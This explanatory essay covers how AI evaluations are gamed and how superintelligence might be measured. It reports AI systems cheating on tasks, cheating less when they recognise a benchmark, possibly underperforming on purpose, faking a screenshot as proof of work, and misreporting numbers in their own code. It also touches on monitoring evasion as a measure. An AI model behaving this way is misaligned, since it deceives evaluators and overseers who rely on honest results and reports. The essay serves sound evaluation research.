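Telling models not to cheat reduced cheating but did not stop it. With the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden methods and warned of automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under at least one of the stricter prompts. Models also searched the web less and probed the test's software more.

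Evidence on whether better models cheat more is mixed. Rogero cites two studies that generally found they do, each with an exception for one company's models, and a third that found the opposite. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 6, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. In one experiment, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% after a line in the prompt identified the task as part of a benchmark (peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). A model that deliberately underperformed would fail a test of an ability it has.

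### The best of many runs

A developer can inflate a model's score even if the model doesn't cheat. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of a test's 100 questions correctly. It will usually score between 45% and 55%. If the developer runs the test 27 times and publishes the highest score, that score will average about 60%.

The number 27 comes from the Cohere-led team's finding that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on LMArena before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. LMArena disputed parts of the study. The versions were different models, so some of the gap between the best and the rest may have been real, but choosing the highest score also favours versions that scored well by luck.

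Meta then advertised the second-place ranking of an experimental version tuned for conversation, which the public could not download. The downloadable version came about 32nd when LMArena tested it.

Publishing the best run is reasonable if the question is whether a system can ever do something and anyone can check the result. It is misleading if readers take it for typical performance, because one success may be luck. Results also depend on the amount of computing used. flyingpenguin's *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down* describes a June 2026 evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in which scores in software, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity changed with how much text a model could produce and how many attempts it had.

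A score is less trustworthy if the report doesn't say how many attempts were made or if outsiders cannot reproduce it. As with business trials, the remedy is to set the number of runs in advance and report them all.

### Hidden helpers and staged demonstrations

In April 2025, US prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. The company, which had raised more than $40 million, had told investors that its AI could complete online purchases without human help. Prosecutors allege that the rate of automation was effectively zero, and that workers in a call centre in the Philippines placed the orders by hand.

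A customer who saw only the finished orders could not have told whether software or hidden workers had processed them. But workers take breaks, slow down at busy times, and cannot suddenly handle a thousand orders at once, whereas software can if it has enough computing power. A tester can therefore look for hidden workers by requesting many copies of the same task at an odd hour. Inspecting the system's records is a better check. If the system is a robot, the tester can also block the radio link to any remote operator.

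Staged demonstrations can mislead even when the system did everything shown. In December 2023, Google published a video in which its Gemini model seemed to follow a person's drawings and hand movements and talk about them in real time. Google had given the model still pictures and typed prompts, and had shortened the pauses. At one point the model appeared to recognise rock, paper, scissors from the gestures alone, but Google had shown it all three gestures together, with a hint that they were part of a game.

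AI agents can also fake evidence. Secure AI Now reports that in one incident METR documented in 2026, an agent made a fake screenshot. A judge who accepts pictures or summaries as proof of finished work can be fooled this way, and the best safeguard is to try the finished product. The equivalent for a company's demonstration is to let a stranger choose the task and to film it without cuts.

### What the defences cost

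No single defence blocks every route.

| Defence | Guards against | What gets past it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private or freshly written tasks | Contamination | Practice on close copies, faulty graders | Experts' time, and less outside scrutiny |
| Random draws from a large pool | Hand-picked tasks | Contamination of the whole pool | Building the pool |
| Conditions fixed in advance | Choosing the best run or the kindest rule afterwards | Anything the rules overlook | Little money, but mistakes are harder to correct |
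| Independent runs | Selective reporting, hidden help, staging | Contamination | Computing, skilled staff and access to the model |
| Transcript review | Cheating and looked-up answers | Memories that leave no trace in the record | Hours of reading |
| Repeated trials | Luck | Faults that recur in every run | A multiple of the computing bill |

Random draws and repeated trials do not correct for contamination. In the earlier example, a random draw of 100 questions from the contaminated test would contain about 30 that the system had seen, and the expected score would still be 56.5%. Ten more runs would only estimate that inflated score more precisely.

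Private tasks deal with contamination directly. OpenAI recommends them, citing GDPval as an example, but admits that they take a lot of resources. Secrecy also makes faults harder to find. Zhu's and Wang's teams could audit benchmarks because the benchmarks' code was public. A sensible compromise is to keep tasks private while they are in use, let a few outside auditors see them, and publish them once they are retired. Even then, a tester who runs a commercial model usually has to send the questions to its developer's computers.

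Checking the tasks is slow work. In OpenAI's first audit, at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems, for a total of more than 800 reviews. In the second audit, five engineers reviewed each of 286 suspicious tasks, for a total of about 1,430. AI can do some of this with less human effort. Agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of those tasks broken, while the engineers judged 249 broken.

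Reviewing transcripts can also mislead, because a model's account of its work may be false. When peralice skimmed Fable 5.2's runs, the model seemed so honest that the cheating flags looked like grader errors. A closer look showed that the model had misreported numbers in its own code. Reviewers therefore have to check a model's account against the work itself, which takes longer.

Outside evaluators are often not fully independent of the developer. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited reasoning, which outsiders rarely get. In exchange, OpenAI had the right to review and approve what METR published. METR says it did not change its conclusions because of this review, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

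Some precautions take almost no effort. Anyone building a benchmark can run an agent that does nothing and check whether it scores above zero, which would have exposed the fault in τ-bench. Testers can also announce in advance the number of runs and the rule for handling cheating. This risks committing them to a poor harness, like the one that held back models on ARC-AGI-3, but they can publish a corrected result next to the original.

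### The tests that are hardest to game

A test is easiest to game when its questions are public, software marks the answers, and the developer runs it. It becomes much harder to game if someone writes the tasks after the model is finished, the agent cannot tamper with whatever checks the result, and an outsider watches the work.

Ng's test, in which the job is not disclosed beforehand, is hard to pass without the ability because there is no question paper to leak, and a judge who follows several days of work has many chances to notice a trick. The coffee test is also strong if a stranger picks the house and nobody can control the robot remotely, because everyone can see whether there is coffee in the cup. Business trials also take place in fresh conditions, but a system can succeed in them through luck or deceit.

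Unsolved mathematical problems have no existing answer that could leak, and a small, strict program can check a proof line by line. Failed attempts don't make a correct proof any less valid, so publishing only the best run is harmless when the question is whether the system can find a proof at all. Testers still have to make sure that the program is checking the right statement and that people did not supply the main ideas.

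All these tests produce few results for what they cost. A test with five jobs or a dozen kitchens cannot distinguish between two models whose success rates differ by three percentage points, but a benchmark with thousands of questions can. Developers who want to show a small improvement over last month's model will therefore keep quoting these large benchmarks, even though they are the easiest kind of test to game.

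## What would show that an AI is superintelligent?

A test for superintelligence has to specify which people the system must beat and at how many tasks. Unsolved problems are a natural place to look for superhuman ability, and AI systems solved several famous ones in 2026, but superintelligence means more than solving a few hard problems.

The usual definition of superintelligence, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually all domains of interest. In a 1998 essay, he compared the machine with the best human brains and said it must excel in fields including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Both definitions are far narrower than the US government's usage, which has applied "Super Intelligence" to all AI since September 2026.

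### Better than whom?

A program that reads chest scans better than one radiologist has outperformed one expert, but it has outperformed every individual only if no radiologist reads them better. This is roughly what Google DeepMind's scale of AGI levels requires for its top level. Outperforming an organisation is usually harder, because several radiologists in a good hospital department may read a difficult scan, argue about it and ask a surgeon what she found in an earlier operation.

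Groups are not automatically stronger than their members. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by vote. Genewein and colleagues set the bar for superintelligence at tens of thousands of experts working for ten years, and for this reason they specify that the experts are well coordinated.

Bostrom also distinguishes three possible forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly cleverer.

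Each form of superintelligence needs a different test. A test with a generous deadline would not reveal a speed superintelligence, since people could eventually do the same work. Only a task that people could not do however much time they had would reveal a quality superintelligence, and human judges may not recognise a right answer to such a task.

### The Einstein test

In early 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed training an AI only on text written up to about 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity. In 1915 Einstein completed this theory, which explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. Hassabis proposed the test as a criterion for AGI, and it is a better test of AGI than of superintelligence because one person has already done the task.

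Physicists can recognise a right answer on this test because they know what the theory should look like. The AI could also check its own work without any later knowledge. Nineteenth-century astronomers had found that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts, and general relativity accounts for the difference. A system could generate thousands of theories and discard every one that got Mercury's orbit wrong.

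The training data are a bigger problem. A team that includes the economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth has built Ranke-4B, a family of small models trained only on historical texts. They learned from about 80 billion tokens (words and pieces of words), while leading modern models learn from many trillions. The earliest Ranke model's data stop at 1913, which is too late for a strict version of the test because Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published a draft of general relativity that year, with much of the mathematics in place.

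Old collections also contain newer material, such as a modern introduction to a Victorian book. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford had this problem in 2026 with talkie, a larger model that was meant to contain no information from after 1930. It contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933.

Michael Hla came closer to running Hassabis's test in 2026, with a small model trained on texts from before 1900. When Hla described the results of landmark experiments to it, the model sometimes suggested that light comes in definite quantities, or that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Both ideas are part of modern physics, but the model could not reason well enough to build a theory from them. Someone who already knew the later physics had also chosen which experiments to describe.

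No model appears to have passed this test. That is weak evidence about AI's limits, because a model trained only on old texts may not have learned enough to reason about difficult problems. The leading models of 2026 can reason well, but they were trained on textbooks about relativity. Until someone can train a model to reason as well without modern knowledge, an open problem is the better test of discovery.

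### Quantum gravity and the story behind it

The physicist David Deutsch argues that conversation alone does not show general intelligence, which requires creating new knowledge. At an event in Berlin in September 2025, Sam Altman asked Deutsch whether he would change his mind if a future model called GPT-8 worked out quantum gravity and could explain how it had done so, including which problems it had been thinking about and why it chose quantum gravity. Deutsch said he thought that would convince him, and Altman agreed to treat it as the test.

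Quantum gravity is the missing theory that would reconcile general relativity with quantum mechanics. It is a better target than relativity in that no answer exists for a model to memorise, but an answer would be much harder to test. The effects of quantum gravity should become strong at energies about a million billion times higher than those in the largest particle accelerator, so an AI could write down a consistent theory and physicists might still argue for decades about whether it describes the real world.

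Deutsch is interested in the story behind a discovery because it is meant to distinguish a discoverer from a machine that stumbles on an answer. Einstein noticed for himself that Newton's theory of gravity conflicted with his own earlier work, and he decided that the conflict mattered, which led him to general relativity. But a model's later account of its reasoning can be false, as has happened with models that cheated, so a judge should prefer records the system made as it worked.

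### The mathematics of 2026

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that about 10,000 agents had found in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The solution shows that speeds in the equations of fluid flow can become infinite ("blow up") when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November. Mathematicians had been unable to prove the hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers, since 1859.

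No individual had managed either of these results, so in that respect they are stronger than anything the Einstein test requires. But they are weaker in that people had already stated both problems precisely. Hassabis has said that coming up with a really good conjecture is harder than proving one. By that standard, matching Einstein's achievement would mean coming up with the Riemann hypothesis.

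Two successes are also a very small sample. OpenAI's October 6 release is more informative because the number of attempts is known. In *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model solved or made progress on 372 of them, about 9%, and OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts. For comparison, Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians in history, published about 1,500 papers over about sixty years.

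The 9% cannot be compared with human performance, because nobody gave the same 4,000 problems to human mathematicians, and some may have been open mainly because few people had tried them. Still, no individual could have made progress on so many research problems so quickly, which is what Bostrom's speed superintelligence would look like if it were limited to mathematics.

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a system can try an idea, quickly find out whether it works and try again, without waiting for laboratory experiments or other people's decisions. Proving a theorem doesn't require the social skills or general wisdom on Bostrom's list. AlphaFold was also superhuman in one field without being superintelligent, although it was narrower than the models of 2026, which can do a great deal besides mathematics.

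### What exactly passed?

People may have contributed more to the proof than the headlines suggested. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies seeing that work and says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. A computer check can show only that the proof is valid, so it cannot resolve this dispute.

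The dispute matters for the test because choosing a promising method is often the hardest part of a proof. If Buckmaster is right, 10,000 agents carried out an idea that came from people. On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that the equations blow up even without an outside force. They made it with a lot of help from AI, but nobody claims that the AI worked alone.

Even if nobody helped OpenAI's agents, it would be unclear whether the model, the team of agents or the laboratory had passed. One copy of the model did not solve the problem in 88 hours. The whole team put in 880,000 agent-hours, as much time as 440 people work in a year at 2,000 hours each. OpenAI also chose the problem, built the harness and paid for the computing.

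Treating the team as a single system is reasonable and fits Bostrom's idea of collective superintelligence, but the agents should then be compared with a human team. Under the standard that Genewein and colleagues propose, even 10,000 experts would put in a combined 100,000 working years. Mathematicians have never organised anything like that for Navier–Stokes. The agents therefore did better than mathematicians actually had, which is remarkable, but nobody knows how mathematicians would have done with the same coordination and money.

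Testers could measure each layer's contribution by changing one layer at a time. They could give a single agent as much computing time as the whole team had, which would show how much the teamwork contributed. They could also let an outsider choose the next ten problems. If the team then failed at all ten, much of the credit for its earlier success would belong to whoever had chosen a problem that was ready to be solved.

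### Judging what no program can check

A small program can check a proof that no human understands, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Factoring a huge number is similar, since anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors together. In such cases, a weak judge can assess a much stronger system. However, only about 45% of the papers in OpenAI's October release came with code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, and the company withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error.

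Strategy is much harder to judge. A government that follows an AI's advice in a trade dispute sees one outcome and never learns what other advice would have produced. A wise plan can fail through bad luck. Judges could ask the AI for thousands of forecasts and score them later without special expertise, but they would have to wait ten years to score a ten-year forecast.

Research taste, the ability to pick good problems and promising ways to attack them, presents the same difficulty. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to measure part of it by having AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. They generated proposals with Claude Opus 4.6 and asked experienced safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers could revise their scores after discussing their disagreements. Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements that the researchers described as strongly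 confident, which left 92 pairs in which one proposal was preferred.

Another experienced researcher would agree with the preferred choice an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, or on about 55 of the 92 pairs. Random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

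These failures are striking because models of the same generation have solved famous problems in mathematics. But TASTE measures agreement with people, so it could not identify a superintelligent judge. A model with far better taste than any human would sometimes disagree with the experts because they were wrong, and lose a mark each time. The score alone cannot distinguish such a model from a bad one. TASTE can show that a model falls short of human judgement, at least if that judgement is good, but not that a model exceeds it.

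*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) avoids this by judging models on the results of their experiments. Each model gets a fixed research problem, designs experiments, learns from the results and tries again. The test measures how much computing the model needs. A researcher who reaches an expert's score with half as much computing has twice the expert's experimental taste. Expert performance doesn't limit how high a model can score on this scale.

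Across the 20 models that Jaffe and Sherburn tested, the computing advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Hall and Myers (2026) note in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that AI now exceeds the human expert baseline. That baseline is the best attempt on each of eight tasks by a pool of 24 experts, with at least two people per task. Beating the best of a few people is good evidence of expert ability, but it falls far short of beating every individual.

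TasteVal also starts after someone has chosen the problem. Hall and Myers studied that choice in political economy, with a leading political scientist's published work as the comparison. They found that the newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) found nearly the reverse in computer science. It compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with what research communities went on to do. Models were fairly good at finding the directions a community was working on, and much worse at turning them into concrete approaches. The two results may differ because they cover different fields, or because one compares AI with a single scholar and the other with a whole research community.

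A proposal that resembles no human paper could be bad or brilliant, and a superintelligence should be able to produce brilliant ones. In *IdeaTaste*, experts who did not know which proposals came from AI rated these unusual ones lowest, which suggests that the models were mostly wrong rather than ahead of their time. This evidence is not conclusive, because experts have often misjudged ideas that later transformed their field, but nothing so far suggests that they are overlooking brilliant AI proposals.

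### AI that improves AI

Some measures record what AI does in practice instead of comparing it with people. One is the share of AI research that AI performs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking this share, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how companies allocate their computing power.

The share of work can be a misleading guide to the effect on progress. If AI takes over a fraction s of the work and does it k times as fast as people did, while people do the rest at the old pace, then

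speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

An AI that does 90% of the work ten times as fast as people makes the whole project only 5.3 times as fast. Even if it did its share instantly, the project would be no more than ten times as fast, because people would still be doing the other tenth.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes how automated research might lead to superintelligence. A better model does more research, which produces an even better model, and so on. If each round of this loop is faster than the last with the same amount of computing power, AI could go from human level to far beyond it in steps that no human could follow.

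The best evidence so far comes from METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. In an earlier version of the same piece, Davidson takes it to show that extra AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress. He thinks this refutes the most pessimistic economists, who expected a shortage of computing for experiments to cancel such gains. The shortage could still matter later.

Other readers doubt that AI labour caused the acceleration, including the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread that began in 2024 and is still updated. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for solving practice problems. Nobody credited AI labour then, because coding agents were not good enough. Anthropic's models made a similar jump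 in late 2025, possibly because the company adopted the same training method later.

This alternative is plausible, and a graph of model scores cannot rule it out. A company could get a clearer answer by running similar research projects with and without AI help. But even a large effect would not prove superintelligence, because thousands of fast, competent assistants who never had an original idea could also double the pace of a laboratory.

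### A scale for autonomy

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) ranks AI systems from AAI-0, a program that follows a fixed script, to AAI-4, full AGI, and AAI-5, superintelligence. Chojecki scores each system from 0 to 1 on ten axes, including autonomy, planning, memory, physical action and economic output, and combines the scores with a weighted geometric mean. The scale is modelled on the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's 1964 proposal to rank civilisations by how much energy they use.

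A geometric mean penalises uneven ability. With equal weights, a system that scores 1 on nine axes and 0.01 on the tenth has an ordinary average of 0.90 but a geometric mean of 0.63. If the tenth score were zero, the geometric mean would be zero too. This fits Bostrom's requirement that a superintelligence excel in almost every domain, but the weight given to physical action could then determine whether a brilliant system without a body scores above zero.

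The most useful part of the scale is how it measures self-improvement. Suppose an agent rewrites its own software and its score on a set of tasks rises from 60 to 70. Over the same period, an unmodified copy's score rises from 60 to 63, perhaps because the websites it uses have become easier to navigate. Chojecki subtracts the copy's gain from the agent's and credits the agent with seven points.

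The scale also records how much of an improvement the agent made by itself. An evaluator gives separate marks for proposing the change, carrying it out and checking it. An agent that proposed the change alone, made 80% of the edits and ran half of the checks would score 0.77 if the three stages counted equally. A similar record for the Navier–Stokes proof, including who chose the method, would have settled much of the dispute between Buckmaster and OpenAI.

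Despite its name, the scale still involves comparison with humans. The top of an axis can be the performance of an expert team, and the scoring formula caps anything higher at 1. A system ten times as good as that team would get the same score as a system that only matched it. The axes can therefore help to recognise AGI, but they are of little use for measuring how far a system has gone past it.

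Chojecki instead defines superintelligence through growth. The paper proves that an AAI-3 agent, one level below AGI, eventually reaches AAI-5 if it keeps improving fast enough. The result depends on that condition, because gains that shrink too quickly have a limit. If an agent gains ten points in its first round and each later gain is half the one before, it will never gain more than 20 points in total. Davidson also asks whether real systems can keep up the pace. Chojecki's experiments can't answer this because they use synthetic data.

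### Perplexity as a yardstick

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which they call their "closest approximation of model IQ", as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. This measure involves neither a human opponent nor the usual kind of task.

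Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it has never seen and, before each token, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If p₁, p₂, … are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually appeared, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

If the model gives each correct token a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, meaning it is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options. If the probability is 1/2 each time, its perplexity is 2. A perfect predictor would score 1. The average inside the brackets, including its minus sign, is the model's loss, also called log-perplexity. Lower is better for both perplexity and loss.

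Predicting the next line of a proof is easier for a system that understands the proof. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most modern AI methods only harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor on a vast amount of text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own figures to support a shared measure.

GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce the groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for that model. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

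Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one.

It is unclear whether the new rate will last. One ordinary explanation, from *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), is that OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up its basic training, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. A company can only catch up like that once. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that OpenAI used a small amount of test text.

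None of these numbers marks the point where superintelligence begins. Human performance cannot be the threshold, because Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that people predict text worse than even fairly small models of that time, which were plainly not superintelligent. The lowest possible loss is also unknown, because some of any text is unpredictable. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

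The limits in OpenAI's proposal are supposed to be relative to people, but perplexity does not compare models with people. Someone would have to use tests like the ones above to work out separately what a model at 0.70 can do that people cannot. Constantin points out that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be.

### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomes OpenAI's openness and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after its basic training. But he sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises.

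Loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after the initial training. Anthropic compared several models' loss with their scores on AECI, an index of capabilities.

| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but very different abilities. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but was less capable. Mowshowitz similarly argues that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, so anyone who tracked only loss would have missed most of the progress in AI during that period.

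Kaplan's next objection is that a company can change a model's perplexity without changing what the model can do. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable without using that letter. It would look harmless under a rule that sets a minimum perplexity.

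Even honest companies can get figures that are hard to compare. Suppose one model splits a passage into 100 tokens and gives each correct token a probability of 1/4. Another treats each pair of those tokens as a single token and gives each of the 50 correct tokens a probability of 1/16. Both models assign the passage the same probability, but the first has a perplexity of 4 and the second 16. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would correct for this, but not for the fact that each company measures loss on its own private code. Kaplan says outsiders can compare only the slopes of the two companies' curves.

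His last objection is that a limit on loss would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. Lorica (2026) repeats this worry in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* and adds that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models.

OpenAI does not appear to have answered Kaplan yet, but Pachocki's earlier post had already conceded part of Kaplan's case. It listed the difficulty of comparing companies and the omission of later training among the challenges, and proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan also wants several measures, including a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. The two companies disagree more about how much importance to give loss than about what to measure.

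Larsen and colleagues think that a neutral third party could fairly easily create a shared set of test texts and that auditors would notice crude tricks. Because a perplexity limit doesn't cover reinforcement learning, they would add other limits rather than reject this one. But they also think existing base models may be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through further training alone. If they are right, a system could become superintelligent without its perplexity falling.

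Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates the size of this effect in models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as at the frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, a fixed limit on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, since a real limit would make companies work much harder on other ways to improve their models.

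On December 5, METR proposed a further explanation for why OpenAI's loss has broken sharply from its old trend while two broad indexes of capability have not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how much they benefit from producing more text as they work on a problem. A model might predict each word better and still gain little from a long chain of reasoning, while another might make up for weaker prediction by thinking for longer. METR published the hypothesis in what it describes as a less thoroughly reviewed note. If the hypothesis is right, a measure of superintelligence would have to specify how long the system may think, as well as how well it predicts.

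## What do these tests measure?

Perplexity, bank balances and game scores all record what a system does. Whether any of them measures intelligence depends partly on whether intelligence consists of behaviour, which philosophers were debating long before a machine could pass the Turing test. It also depends on whether there is a single general ability to measure.

### A machine that looks up its replies

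In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. His main example is a machine that stores every possible hour-long typed conversation in which the second speaker sounds like an ordinary, sensible person, and that produces its replies only by looking them up. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the reply it contains. When the judge types again, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three remarks so far, and so on until the hour is up.

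Block's table-lookup machine would pass the Turing test whatever the judge typed. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) quotes Block's conclusion that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". Block attributes all the intelligence it displays to its programmers.

The table would be impossibly large. Suppose the judge types 30 remarks in an hour and chooses each one from only 1,000 possibilities. The machine would need a reply for each of the 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, possible sequences of remarks, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

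No real chatbot can have passed the Turing test by looking up every reply in a stored list, because the list would be too large to exist. A real program has to work out most of its replies from much less stored material. For that reason, David Dowe and Alan Hájek proposed in the 1990s that the test should also require a machine to be of reasonable size.

Block's defenders reply that the size of his lookup table is irrelevant. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin writes that the table proves that good output alone doesn't make a system intelligent. How large an unintelligent system has to be to produce such output is a separate question.

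A single imaginary exception refutes Turing if he was defining thinking, but an exception that cannot exist does little harm if he was proposing a good practical sign of it. In 1952 he told BBC listeners that asking whether a machine could pass the test was not the same as asking whether machines think, but was "near enough for our present purposes".

McDermott denies that the table is obviously stupid. Suppose scientists write a program that models a human mind. Automatic rules could then convert it into a faster program that computes less during the conversation and looks up more. Carried far enough, this conversion would produce a table like Block's. McDermott argues that anyone who credits the original program with thoughts should credit the converted one too. Block's side can answer that all the thinking happened during the conversion and the table only stores the results. Still, McDermott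 has shown that "it only looks things up" is an incomplete description, because it leaves out how the table got the right contents.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* raises a different objection to Block, arguing that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If so, a better behavioural test could show that it lacks intelligence.

### The Chinese room

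In 1980 the philosopher John Searle made a related objection about understanding. He imagined someone who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with an English rule book. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person inside matches the shapes of the characters to the rules, copies out the characters the rules call for and passes them back. The people outside think they are dealing with a Chinese speaker, but the person inside doesn't understand the questions or the answers.

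According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle's narrow conclusion is that programming a computer may make it appear to understand language without producing real understanding, so the Turing test is inadequate. His broader conclusion is that minds must result from biological processes, which computers can only simulate. Block's example depends on a crude method, but the rule book in Searle's example can be as sophisticated as the programmers like, so a better program would not answer his argument.

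A common reply is that the person is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rule book, leave the room and still not understand Chinese.

Other critics think the room's real problem is its lack of contact with the world. In *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad proposes a Total Turing Test, which covers everything people can do with their bodies as well as with words. To pass, a robot would have to pick out the objects its words refer to. Harnad considers this test immune to Searle's argument but concedes that no Turing test can guarantee that a body has a mind.

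Turing anticipated this kind of objection in 1950. Anyone who demands proof that a machine has thoughts and feelings behind its words could not get that proof for other people either, since nobody can experience another person's mind. People usually avoid the argument by following what Turing called the "polite convention that everyone thinks", and he saw no reason to treat machines differently.

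Maudlin does see a reason to demand more evidence of intelligence from machines than from people. A shopper can tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a plant, but should stop trusting glances after learning that people have been making convincing fakes. Similarly, a clever answer from a person with a normal brain and no phone is better evidence of intelligence than the same answer from a machine that engineers built to give such answers. This is a good argument, but it doesn't establish how much evidence would be enough. When another commenter raised that question, Maudlin replied that output alone would never be enough.

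For many purposes, it doesn't matter how a system produces its results. A patient needs the right diagnosis, and a design for a deadly virus would be as dangerous from a lookup table as from a person. But even people who care only about results have reason to study a system's internal processes, because two systems that give the same answers throughout an exam can answer the next question differently, and knowing how a system works helps to predict what it will do in untested situations.

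### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky drew the standard distinction between competence and performance in 1965. Competence is what speakers know about their language, and performance is what they say, which also depends on tiredness, distraction and memory. Someone who knows English can therefore still get lost halfway through a long sentence.

Block distinguishes dispositions from capacities in much the same way. A disposition is what a system will do in given circumstances, while a capacity is what it could do if it also had the right motives and working inputs and outputs. A paralysed person keeps the capacity for intelligent behaviour, as does an intelligent machine programmed to believe that acting intelligently is against its interests.

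Tests record performance, but testers usually want to know about competence. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled when OpenAI changed two settings without changing the model. A tester has to rule out poor instructions, a poor harness and lack of effort before treating a failure as evidence that a model lacks an ability.

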